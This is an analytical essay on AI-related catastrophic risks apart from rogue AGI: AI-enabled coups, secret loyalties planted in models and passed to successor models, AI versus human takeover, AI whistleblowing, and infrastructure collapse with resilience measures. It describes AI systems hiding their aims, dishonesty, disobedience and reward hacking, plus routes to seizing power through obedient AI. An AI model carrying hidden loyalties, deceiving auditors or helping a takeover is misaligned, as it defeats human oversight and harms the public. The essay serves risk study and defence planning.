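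They still want society to prepare. On misuse, they observe that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so the better place for defences is in the email filters and security practices that protect the recipient. They favour resilience over attempts to stop the spread of AI, because such attempts concentrate the technology in a few hands and create single points of failure, and because resilience remains useful when forecasts turn out wrong.

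Nielsen expects machines of almost magical ability and Narayanan and Kapoor do not, yet all three would strengthen defences outside the AI system. Their agreement is good evidence that the case for preparation doesn't require belief in a rogue AGI. It doesn't show that the defences will work, since neither side tested them. They also differ on how much preparation is justified. Nielsen's argument could justify a slowdown and spending on the scale of the fire code. Narayanan and Kapoor's supports something closer to ordinary good practice in security and public health, and they oppose most restrictions on who may have AI. Their forecast is open to dispute, but a reader who finds it too reassuring can reject it and still accept most of the defences they list.

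### Three claims to keep apart

People who agree that preparation doesn't depend on a rogue AGI may mean quite different things. They may mean that other threats are enough to justify preparation, that other threats justify most of it, or that rogue AGI deserves less weight than it gets. An invented example separates the three. Suppose a defence costs $1 billion a year. Each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe through misuse that would cost $10 trillion, and the defence lowers that chance by a fifth. The expected saving is

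0.001 × 0.2 × $10 trillion = $2 billion a year.

The risk of misuse or accident is enough to make the defence worth building, even for someone who puts the probability of a rogue AGI at zero. This is the claim that the arguments establish, and it requires only a real chance of serious misuse or accident and a defence that does some good at a reasonable cost. But each measure has to be judged separately. A plan to keep the water supply running after every AI system turns hostile might not meet these conditions if misuse were the only danger.

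To tell whether other threats justify most of the preparation, we need to know how much the defence would save against a rogue AGI. If a rogue AGI also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a separate catastrophe of the same size, and the defence lowers that chance by a tenth, this adds $1 billion to the benefit, and misuse accounts for two-thirds of the total. If the chance is one in 200, it adds $5 billion, and misuse's share falls to two-sevenths. Nielsen gives no probabilities, and they can't be derived from his analogies or Bostrom's typology, so these arguments don't settle whether other threats justify most of the preparation.

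The claim that rogue AGI deserves less weight has the least support. Discovering a second danger does not reduce the first, so adding misuse to the example leaves the risk from a rogue AGI unchanged. Nielsen finds that risk plausible but wants it to take up a smaller share of people's attention and effort, which is a judgement about which dangers are neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor do give rogue AGI less weight, but they assume from the start that AI will not become superhuman in the relevant sense, and the usefulness of email filters is not evidence for that assumption.

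## Assessing seizure of power by people

Most of the examples used to argue for preparing even if no AGI goes rogue involve terrorists or accidents. People who want to rule with the help of AI pose a different problem, because they may already hold high office or run the company whose systems everyone else depends on.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always needed soldiers who obey, officials who enforce decrees, and workers who produce something to tax, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to take over a state, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence spreads power through society, and that even dictators rely on others. They call people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history.

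A coup can start with very few soldiers. Sixty deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*. Such plots work when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, whether because it fears bloodshed, is confused or believes the plotters have already won. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

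AI could remove the check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The report concerns systems that outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyber attack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if the system needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The comparison with the brain is a large assumption, and a coup takes physical force as well as thought. But the argument would hold at much lower figures, because a plotter who needed only a few battalions could replace them with far fewer than a billion workers.

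### How a few people could gain an obedient force

The most visible route is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. Suppose a country under threat from a rival buys robots to replace its infantry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which takes priority when the two conflict. Years later he orders the robots to close the legislature, and they obey. Forethought describes a similar case, which shows that a coup can happen this way even if nobody is planning one when the engineers write the robots' specification.

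Leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, and the threat of war weakens scrutiny. Generals are used to weapons that follow instructions and may not trust one that sometimes refuses. It is also hard to say what robots should do instead of obeying. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each accuse the other of breaking the law, and a robot that has to judge between them could get it wrong.

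Obedient AI in the civil service would be dangerous even without robots. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce neglected laws only against opponents, and could fill an electoral commission with AI systems that follow the leader's orders.

A secret loyalty could also outlast the model it was planted in. In the scenario that most worries Forethought, a chief executive replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors. Eventually these AI systems design the control systems for military robots, which pass the army's tests and wait for his order. Inspecting the robots when the army buys them might be too late, because the AI systems that prepared them for inspection would already be working for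 him.

When Forethought published the report, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. It is unclear whether later versions will be harder to catch. 80,000 Hours gives some reasons for optimism. Auditors could test a model in many situations, study its internal workings, and look for the peculiar training data that a hidden loyalty might require. These audits could still fail if the company withheld the data or had much better AI than the auditors. The danger therefore depends heavily on how far one company gets ahead.

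A large lead would be dangerous even if nobody hid anything, because it could give a few people exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of competitors, and cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. AI that improves AI could widen a small lead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. Inside the winning organisation, staff may lose access to dangerous capabilities while the chief executive keeps it. Automation may also replace the researchers who would otherwise need that access.

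Someone in this position might hack an army's autonomous weapons, if it had any. If one company's AI had designed them all, a single flaw could make many weapons vulnerable at once. Someone could also build a private force, even if the army had not automated. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company openly builds factories and general-purpose robots, and its chief executive orders them to make armed drones when the government tries to break the company up. This is the most demanding route, since the company would need trillions of dollars and a vast industrial base before anyone intervened. The scenario suggests that regulators should consider what a factory could make as well as what it makes now.

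### One step apart from AI takeover

Davidson reduces the danger to three steps that closely match a simple model of AI takeover.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| **2: the step that differs** | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

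The two threat models differ in who directs the AI and therefore chooses who benefits. The methods of seizing power are much the same, so many defences work against both.

Early warning should be easier for a seizure of power by a small group than for misalignment, except where the group's control rests on an AI system's secret loyalty to it. Detecting misalignment requires finding out what a system learned in training, which a deceptive system might hide. A group's control over a system depends largely on how an institution is run, and outsiders with enough access can find out who may approve a training run, who can use a model without safeguards, and whether anyone reviews the logs.

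Control by a small group is also closer to normal than the model suggests, because a few executives already run each leading AI company. The probability of a coup therefore depends mostly on whether they get an AI both able and willing to help them break the law, and whether institutions become too weak to stop them.

### Losing power while elections continue

Most people could also lose power without a coup. Hadshar described one such future in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, American parties use AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the AI favours people who approve of what the companies are doing. Almost nobody has a job, so voters pick whichever candidate offers the best handouts. They are growing richer and don't complain. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people hear and believe.

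The process starts when human labour loses its value. People can now withhold their work, and Hadshar points out that nobody can take this asset from them, even by locking them up. According to 80,000 Hours, about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for labour. If that money went to the owners of AI, strikes would lose their force and governments would depend on a few companies for revenue. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which a state funded by oil rather than taxes becomes less accountable to its citizens.

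A company whose AI does AI research could then get better AI, which would do the research faster, and competitors that start a few months later may never catch up. The company could also spend its profits on more computing power to run more AI workers. Hadshar notes that companies are slow to turn money into human labour, because people have particular skills, object to some tasks and take years to raise, but can copy an AI worker as soon as they have the chips.

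Voters might still stop a seizure of power if they understood what was happening, but Hadshar mainly worries that they won't understand. Change may come too fast to follow, companies may keep their best systems secret, and people may rely on AI advisers that slightly favour their makers. 80,000 Hours admits that this is the least studied part of the argument and that human defences against persuasion may already be quite good.

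In the most extreme version, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. Besides growing fast, the leader would, according to the profile itself, have to start with over half of world GDP, give up gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading. No country today has more than a quarter of world GDP. A leader with a monopoly on advanced AI might reach half, but other countries would have strong reasons to resist long before then.

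Power can also concentrate more slowly, without a seizure, through steps that might all be legal and popular. This overlaps with gradual disempowerment, in which people as a whole lose influence to AI systems, except that here a few people keep control. Planners can't count on a single moment when soldiers refuse an order or a court blocks a decree. Defences would have to protect things that people rely on all the time, such as independent sources of information and a tax base that doesn't depend on a few companies.

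### Whether human rule would be worse than AI rule

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that an AI taking over the world would be less bad than a person using AI to do so. He calls the piece a rough research note.

Davidson first argues that evolution and daily life have often rewarded people for selfishness, whereas developers reward AI systems for appearing kind and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than society monitors people. He adds that someone who seizes control of the world is likely to be unusually ruthless, and may be sadistic or vengeful. An AI with strange goals might waste the future, but it would be less likely to torture anyone out of spite. He also expects that an AI capable of taking over would avoid enormous blunders that a human ruler might make, although he grants that a ruler who took AI advice could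 avoid them too.

An AI that seized power would not be a typical AI, however, because its training would have failed at least in part. Davidson uses a graph to explain how this could reverse the comparison, and invented numbers can make the same point. Suppose we score the values of people and AI systems, with higher scores for better values. People average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 60, but with a standard deviation of 25, because we know much less about how they will turn out. Only those who score below 30 try to take over. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score below a cut-off c is

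μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (c − μ) / σ,

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the share of the curve below z. This gives about 26 for the people who seize power and about 18 for the AI systems. AI systems are better on average in this example, yet those that take over are worse.

Davidson then qualifies his graph by noting that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for the law and for other people's freedom than on how good their long-term goals are. Developers might give an AI decent goals even if they fail to make it accept correction. In that case, a takeover would be weaker evidence of bad values than the example implies.

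Chatbots' pleasant manners are doubtful evidence of how a future AI ruler would behave. Davidson concedes that companies will increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak lists dishonesty, disobeying instructions and "reward hacking" (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose) among the faults of 2026 models, although he doesn't think these models secretly pursue goals of their own.

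In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one reader raised a stronger objection, that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals could easily cause extinction. Another replied that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed them, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might kill more than 95 per cent of humanity. The first reader answered that most human desires, even the desire to be feared, involve other people. Nobody has ever held such power, so none of these arguments rests on direct evidence, but the risk of extinction still seems the best reason to rate AI takeover as worse.

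Extinction is irreversible, while survivors under a dictator would keep some chance of a better future, though it could be very small. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective in an automated economy, that AI could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after he died, and that a world government would have no foreign enemies. Human rule could therefore last almost as long as AI rule, though a human ruler might change his mind. Davidson thinks some rulers would behave better once their position was safe, because much cruelty serves to win or keep power.

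All these comparisons assume control of the world, but most coups end with control of one country, so their severity depends greatly on where they happen. A coup in a middling state would be terrible for its citizens, but other states would survive, and some could shelter the opposition. Forethought worries most about the country that leads in AI, which it took to be the United States in 2025 and possibly China later, because a ruler there might go on to dominate everyone else.

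### Whether the risk is comparable and more neglected

Davidson considers the risk of an AI-enabled coup comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. The parallel between the two models only partly supports this claim. Both require AI that can overpower a state, so someone who takes AI takeover seriously has no good reason to dismiss AI-enabled coups as fantasy. But the parallel doesn't show that the two are equally likely, and their severity is uncertain enough that either could matter several times more than the other.

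In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on extreme power concentration through AI, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. It gives no comparable figures for AI takeover, so the size of the gap between the two is unclear. Judges, journalists and legislators also work against abuse of power of all kinds, and a technique developed to find hidden goals in a model, out of concern about AI takeover, may also expose a loyalty that a person planted. Probably only part of the problem is neglected, including rules for military AI and limits on what the head of an AI company can do alone.

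Davidson adds that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, it would be worth working on because so few people do. If the two threats are equally likely, an extra person would have to lower the probability of human takeover by ten times as much as they could lower that of AI takeover. An extra person might have this much effect in a field of a few dozen people, but nobody has measured it. Some critics also argue that a human takeover could prevent an AI takeover.

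### The proposed defences

Forethought's main proposals fall on developers, governments and the armed forces.

| Defence | What people would do | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Outside investigators examine a model, its training data, and the code and logs behind it | Hidden loyalties that spread into government and military systems |
| Access for several parties | Companies share most capabilities widely, and dangerous ones with auditors and several public bodies | Capabilities that one person or office has and nobody else can match |
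| Rules for government use | Officials deploy AI that follows the law and serves no party, and no one person commands enough military AI for a coup | An openly obedient army or civil service |
| Independent suppliers | Armed forces buy from several makers, which in turn rely on AI from different companies | A loyalty or flaw that all the weapons share |

Buying from two drone makers offers little protection against an AI company if both makers design their products with that company's AI. An army could leave small groups of robots under separate junior officers, so that a general still has to work through people, or it could require several officials to approve a large operation. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and including an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

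Of these measures, only the rules about command and purchasing count as defensive preparation in the strict sense. One objection to wider access is that dangerous weapons require concentrated power. Forethought answers that a capability too dangerous to publish can still be shared with more than one trusted body.

A leader strong enough to stage a coup might cancel these measures. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and that many people would seize power only if an easy chance arose. This reply seems right about opportunists but much less helpful against a determined president with a loyal majority. 80,000 Hours also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by a company executive harder but a coup by officials easier, which is a reason to give oversight to legislatures and courts as well as ministries.

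### Oversight or the character of the AI

If soldiers protect democracy by refusing illegal orders, AI systems that replace them could refuse such orders too. Forethought wants developers to train systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or planting secret loyalties. It also wants the systems to alert independent bodies when someone asks for such help, a practice it calls "AI whistleblowing".

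Barak thinks that relying on an AI's character to prevent a power grab is doomed to fail. He believes Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance improved civil liberties, but he would not want an "AI Snowden" that leaks classified information. He calls it undemocratic for companies to build one. He also doubts that an AI would know when to act, because in a classified facility it would see only what its operators show it, while a human official can go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news. He expects strong pressure for models that rarely refuse, because armed forces will want predictable systems.

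He would rather use AI to watch the government. An AI monitor can read every document in an archive, so officials can't rely on the volume of records to hide wrongdoing. Its operators can also erase its memory afterwards, so it might be given access to secrets that no human inspector could see. For this to work, legislatures, courts, the press and ordinary citizens need strong AI of their own.

The Snowden objection is a much stronger argument against whistleblowing than against refusal. A robot that declines to fire on a crowd discloses nothing and takes no decision away from an elected body. Refusal can also stop a coup while it is happening, whereas an inspector's report might arrive too late. A fixed rule against firing on citizens is as predictable as anything Barak asks for, although it could slow a state's response to an armed revolt.

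Barak's point about context is harder to answer. As Forethought acknowledges, a plotter could divide a coup into tasks that each look legal, or use AI to write a convincing justification. Someone could also train a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Oversight can fail in other ways, because the leader may ignore, dismiss or choose the overseers. Forethought recommends both refusal and oversight, so much of the disagreement is about how far to trust each. For defensive preparation, there is a strong case for funding oversight, because public bodies can build it themselves and it doesn't depend on how a company trains its models.

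### Whether existing checks would hold

Constitutions, courts, elections and rival politicians already exist to stop people from seizing power. 80,000 Hours accepts that they may be enough. Most powerful people would be worse off if someone else took over, and will fight to prevent it. AI may also prove less capable than the scenarios assume, competition may keep the leading companies close together, and a plotter may not trust an AI with a coup for fear that it is misaligned. Barak argues that as long as democracy survives, voters will not tolerate an economy that leaves most of them with nothing.

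He is less sure that democracy will survive. Legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, and the laws that restrain governments were written without automated surveillance or mass decisions by machines in mind. Mature democracies have also been safe from coups partly through the loyalty of human soldiers, so their history is little guide to what will happen where robots replace those soldiers.

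The objection therefore looks strong for now and weaker as governments automate. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its present level, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. Planners can watch for changes such as an army whose autonomous units could take a capital, an oversight body that runs on the executive's own AI, or a single supplier for both the army and the oversight body. It is easiest to act before the first large purchase, when governments can require several suppliers or joint command by adding a clause to the contract.

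### What restricted models show

Some people already see the danger in how companies handle AI that is good at hacking. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access so that they could repair their systems first. One private company thus decided which infrastructure mattered most and whom to trust with a powerful weapon.

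Several large companies with different interests had the model, and rivals were likely to build similar ones, so nobody had the exclusive access that would make a coup possible. No country had an army of autonomous robots that someone could have used the model to take over. Giving it first to people who secure critical systems was also close to what Forethought had recommended a year earlier.

The episode does support the narrower claim that access to strategically important AI can depend on a few executives, without an agreed public framework. Organisations left off the list had to wait, though a court or election authority might have as good a claim to early protection as a bank. Governments could ask companies to publish their selection criteria and include such bodies. Forethought would add that several parties should monitor even defensive use, since someone who finds a flaw can keep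 it for an attack instead of repairing it.

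## Assessing societal collapse

The courts, legislatures and armies that might stop a seizure of power need electricity, tax revenue and a public that believes what they announce. A society that lost these could break down even if nobody was trying to rule or destroy it. In *Theories and Models*, Roman cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity.

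AI could contribute to societal collapse in two ways. In a sudden cascade, a shock such as a pandemic, a cyberattack or a war spreads through systems that depend on one another. In slow erosion, people lose their jobs, their shared sources of knowledge and their say in decisions, until institutions no longer serve them. The two can combine, because a weakened society copes badly with a shock. They still need separate assessment because preparing for one may not help with the other. For example, a radio network can save lives in a blackout but doesn't help people whose work has lost its value.

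### From a power cut to a food shortage

*Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) defines a cascading failure as one that starts in one piece of infrastructure and disables another that depends on it. Power and communications depend on each other because grid operators need data links to monitor and control their equipment, while phone masts and internet exchanges need electricity. *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2014) reports that in the 2003 blackout that affected much of Italy, the loss of power disabled internet equipment, which caused more power stations to break down.

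The water supply fails next, because electric pumps maintain the pressure. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites a simulation in which power cuts after a hurricane reduced the resilience of drinking-water systems by nearly 50 per cent. It also reports that water systems relied on the return of power for 89 per cent of their recovery, telecommunications for 93 per cent and hospitals for 77 per cent. A hospital can run for a while on its own generator, but it won't get back to normal until the grid recovers.

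*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) traces one such cascade from a severe pandemic to the end of large-scale civilisation. Over some weeks, workers at the power companies fall ill, die or stay at home out of fear, so storm damage isn't repaired quickly and small blackouts become common. Supply and demand drift out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and too few staff remain to restart them. Phones, the internet, water pumps and fuel production stop. Without fuel or communications, spare parts can't reach the grid, so the power stays off. People in cities run short of water and food, and many leave. Unrest breaks society into smaller and smaller groups.

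Some of these links take less than a day, but others take months, which leaves time to act. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that when the small blackouts start, governments and search engines could tell people to store water before the large one.

Each link is plausible, but most real cascades stop early. In 2013 a sniper disabled 17 transformers that supplied Silicon Valley. Repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million, but daily life in California continued. Engineers could bring in parts and labour from places that still had power. A collapse requires damage so widespread that no such places remain. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that how far a failure spreads also depends on how operators run the equipment, so maps of which systems depend on which are not enough to predict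 it.

How many people would survive a very wide failure depends on food. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how far harvests would fall if the world lost its electrical infrastructure. They fitted a statistical model to present yields of wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat, using data on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate. They then removed the industrial inputs from the model. In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, yields fell by 15 to 37 per cent depending on the crop. Once stocks ran out, the fall was 35 to 48 per cent. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia lost up to 75 per cent, while most African countries lost much less.

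The true losses could be greater, because the model leaves out improved crop varieties, for which the researchers had no good global data. It also leaves out the difficulty of getting food to cities without lorries. On the other hand, people could eat the large amounts of corn and soya now grown for animals. Halving the harvest would not have to starve half the world, but avoiding famine would take a level of organisation that the same disaster might destroy.

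### How AI could start a cascade

AI could make the initial shock more likely by helping someone attack a grid or create a pathogen. It could also lead to war. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that a race to AGI can end in only four ways: someone stops it peacefully or by force, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to continue, or they all go on to build superintelligence. If one country seemed close to winning, its rivals would expect to lose their power for good, which would give them a strong motive to sabotage its training runs or bomb its chip factories. Some of those rivals have nuclear weapons.

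Aguirre's conclusion that the race will end either in catastrophic conflict or with AI in charge is too strong. Rivals would attack only if they believed that the lead was real, that it would be decisive and that an attack would remove it, and governments are often unsure about all three. Fear of war could also push them towards an agreement, though he thinks this would take unprecedented coordination. But even a modest increase in the risk of war would be enough to justify preparation, because a war between major powers could damage many grids at once and end the help that countries normally send each other.

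### Harms that accumulate

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a single disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis, in which one superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The paper contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The disruptions add up because they interact. Distrust of the news, for example, makes it harder to respond to an economic crisis, which then deepens the distrust.

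Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't coordinate a response because each faces its own crisis and few citizens trust them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

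The story is an odd illustration of the hypothesis, because a modest shock can make a fragile society collapse under the hypothesis, while blackouts on three continents would be a catastrophe in any society. How much the earlier harms matter depends on whether a fairer and more trusting society would recover from the same attack. It would probably recover better, since rationing water and moving people out of cities depend on cooperation. But Kasirzadeh's thought experiment doesn't include probabilities, so a planner can't use it to work out how much trust is enough.

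### Gradual disempowerment

A gradual loss of human influence could also do lasting harm, without any final shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and cultures keep serving human needs because they depend on people, just as rulers are restrained by their dependence on people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, and unintentionally when they work and spend money. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over people's roles. This can happen even if no AI system disobeys anyone, and competitors will tend to displace any company or government that insists on keeping people in charge.

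The effect on culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, which limited the damage. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, an ideology could spread even if its human followers died out.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one part of society to correct another can just move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If they try to protect themselves by strengthening democracy, AI-made culture gains more influence over the government by shaping what voters want.

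Early signs could be misleading. The paper adapts a simplified economic model in which wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before machines can do every task. A government that waited for wages to fall might respond too late.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two kinds of disempowerment, and only the absolute kind is close to societal collapse. Under relative disempowerment, people have little influence over the future but may be rich and safe, with working power and water. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and markets stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. The paper makes a good case that pressures towards relative disempowerment exist. It is less clear that these would lead to absolute disempowerment, because people who still controlled a state would have strong reasons to reserve food and energy for themselves.

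In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas in history people have organised, resisted and changed course. Kulveit et al. do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This explains why resistance might fail, but doesn't justify leaving resistance out.

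Resistance would not necessarily make society safer. Jedlička points out that a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and argues that the expectation of advanced AI could likewise cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. A revolt against automation might preserve people's influence over their government or become the shock that starts a cascade.

### A long list of harms and a "hot mess"

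Aguirre lists a dozen ways in which AGI could disrupt civilisation. Some concern work and wealth, such as mass unemployment, private companies more powerful than states, and an economy of AI-run firms too fast for anyone to regulate. Others concern knowledge and culture, including floods of convincing fakes, people who no longer understand the systems they rely on, and art and writing made almost entirely by machines. Democracy could lose credibility, and governments could watch everyone. He also includes self-replicating software, weapons expertise for terrorists and rogue states, and an arms race. AGI could also suddenly make easy the things that society relies on being difficult. Public consultation, for instance, might stop working if anyone could submit a million thoughtful letters.

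Keep The Future Human gives three questions for judging each potential harm. Would AGI enable the harm in a way or at a scale that would otherwise be impossible? Would anyone benefit from things that cause it? Are there institutions that would effectively prevent it? The answers "yes, yes, no" indicate a problem. Convincing fakes fit this pattern well because they are easy to make, useful to fraudsters and hard to police. The test is a good way to find neglected problems, but it does not measure how likely or severe they are, and few institutions can guarantee that they will prevent any harm. A stricter version would replace the third question with one about how much of the harm existing institutions would stop.

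The list shows why safeguards inside AI models can't deal with slow erosion. Safeguards can make a model refuse to help build a bomb, but companies that replace their staff with AI, or publishers that fill the internet with machine-written articles, are paying customers using the product as its maker intended.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak guesses that if AGI's arrival goes badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" with no single event to blame. He compares it to the First World War, which no participant intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, voters blame AI for job losses and turn against it. Data centres become harder to build, so companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and withdraws new models from general use, leaving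 only the AI companies and the security services with the best systems. China starts a secret programme in response. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and strikes first.

No step in this story requires an AI that wants power, and several steps are attempts to make people safer. The story therefore gives planners a useful warning about sudden swings in policy. Barak's guess about likelihood is weaker evidence than it may seem, because he defines the hot mess as a catch-all for every bad outcome that has no single cause. His guess also assumes that things go badly, and he thinks it more likely than not that they will go well.

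### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Past collapses did not end humanity, and people later built complex societies again. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so trouble in one region can quickly become global, as happened with COVID-19. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a wider collapse, but not by itself a permanent one. Survivors would also start with tools, books and crops that earlier peoples lacked.

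Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to human extinction. She told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that she thinks recovery is more likely than people expect. Disasters rarely affect everywhere equally, and as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population eventually. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, although they might be scattered in groups too small to last.

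Rodriguez called her study a first step. It doesn't estimate how likely the disasters are or whether survivors might remain without advanced technology indefinitely. Restoring the population is also much easier than restoring hospitals, courts and trade.

Denkenberger and colleagues also think that losing industry would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they give several reasons why civilisation might not return. People have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels and minerals, though landfills contain some of the metal. The climate may become less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years. Technical knowledge could disappear, and a population without industry would be more exposed to a later asteroid or volcanic eruption. Even a society that recovered might be more violent or authoritarian.

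They estimated this from a poll of people at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. On average, respondents thought that a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 16 per cent. Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, put the figure at 7 per cent. These figures are opinions, and the poll respondents had just heard a presentation on the subject and chose among very broad ranges, the highest of which was 10 to 100 per cent.

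We cannot tell from this research whether gradual disempowerment would be reversible. When earlier societies failed to feed their people, they fell apart, and the survivors could start again. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an economy and a state run by AI might keep going without people, in which case there would be no collapse after which survivors could rebuild. The evidence favours eventual recovery from a sudden cascade, but preparation would still be worthwhile because billions of people could die before that recovery began.

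### Defences that work whatever the cause

Moersdorf and colleagues list four possible causes of a global loss of infrastructure: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics; solar storms; coordinated cyberattacks; and a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. In each case the grid fails and most industry stops. The same preparations can therefore help in all four, although a pandemic leaves equipment intact, while an electromagnetic pulse or solar storm may ruin large transformers, which take 12 to 24 months to replace.

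The most direct defence is to protect the grid. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that hardening it against electromagnetic pulses and solar storms would cost about $20 billion in the United States and $100 billion worldwide, with protection against cyberattack costing more. They also propose a cheaper plan for keeping people alive and organised if the grid fails.

| Measure | Estimated cost | Main limit |
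|---|---|---|
| Backup shortwave radio network | $5 million | Carries instructions, not supplies |
| The radio network, tested survival instructions and government plans together | $30–50 million | Nobody has tried the whole plan |
| Hardening the world's grids against pulses and solar storms | About $100 billion | Leaves out cyberattack |
| Several years of stored food | Too high to compete with the other measures | Takes years to build up and raises food demand now |

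The radio network would have ten large stations able to transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers, each with backup power, a laptop and a printer. It would put 80 per cent of the world's population within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, which is a day's journey. The first message would be that there is a plan and people should not panic. Later messages would explain how to treat water, make stoves and hand tools, and adapt a car so that a horse or ox can pull it. Denkenberger and colleagues want organisers to test these instructions on untrained people, and governments to agree in advance where city dwellers would go.

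They think that farming without industry could still feed everyone if people planted more beans and potatoes, fertilised fields with wood ash and cultivated more land. The food would also have to reach people, so they propose moving people closer to farms and fitting ships with sails.

Some emergency foods suit only certain disasters. Factories can use natural gas to grow edible bacteria, and *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that they could meet the world's protein needs within 2.5 to 4.5 years, at a retail price of $3 to $5 per dry kilogram. This might be very useful if volcanic ash or nuclear winter blocked the sun while industry survived, but it would be little use if the grid had failed. It would also come too late to prevent hunger in the first years, since existing food stocks would last only a few months. Small stores of food, water and fuel are still worth having, because they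 give people time to start relocating and planting new crops.

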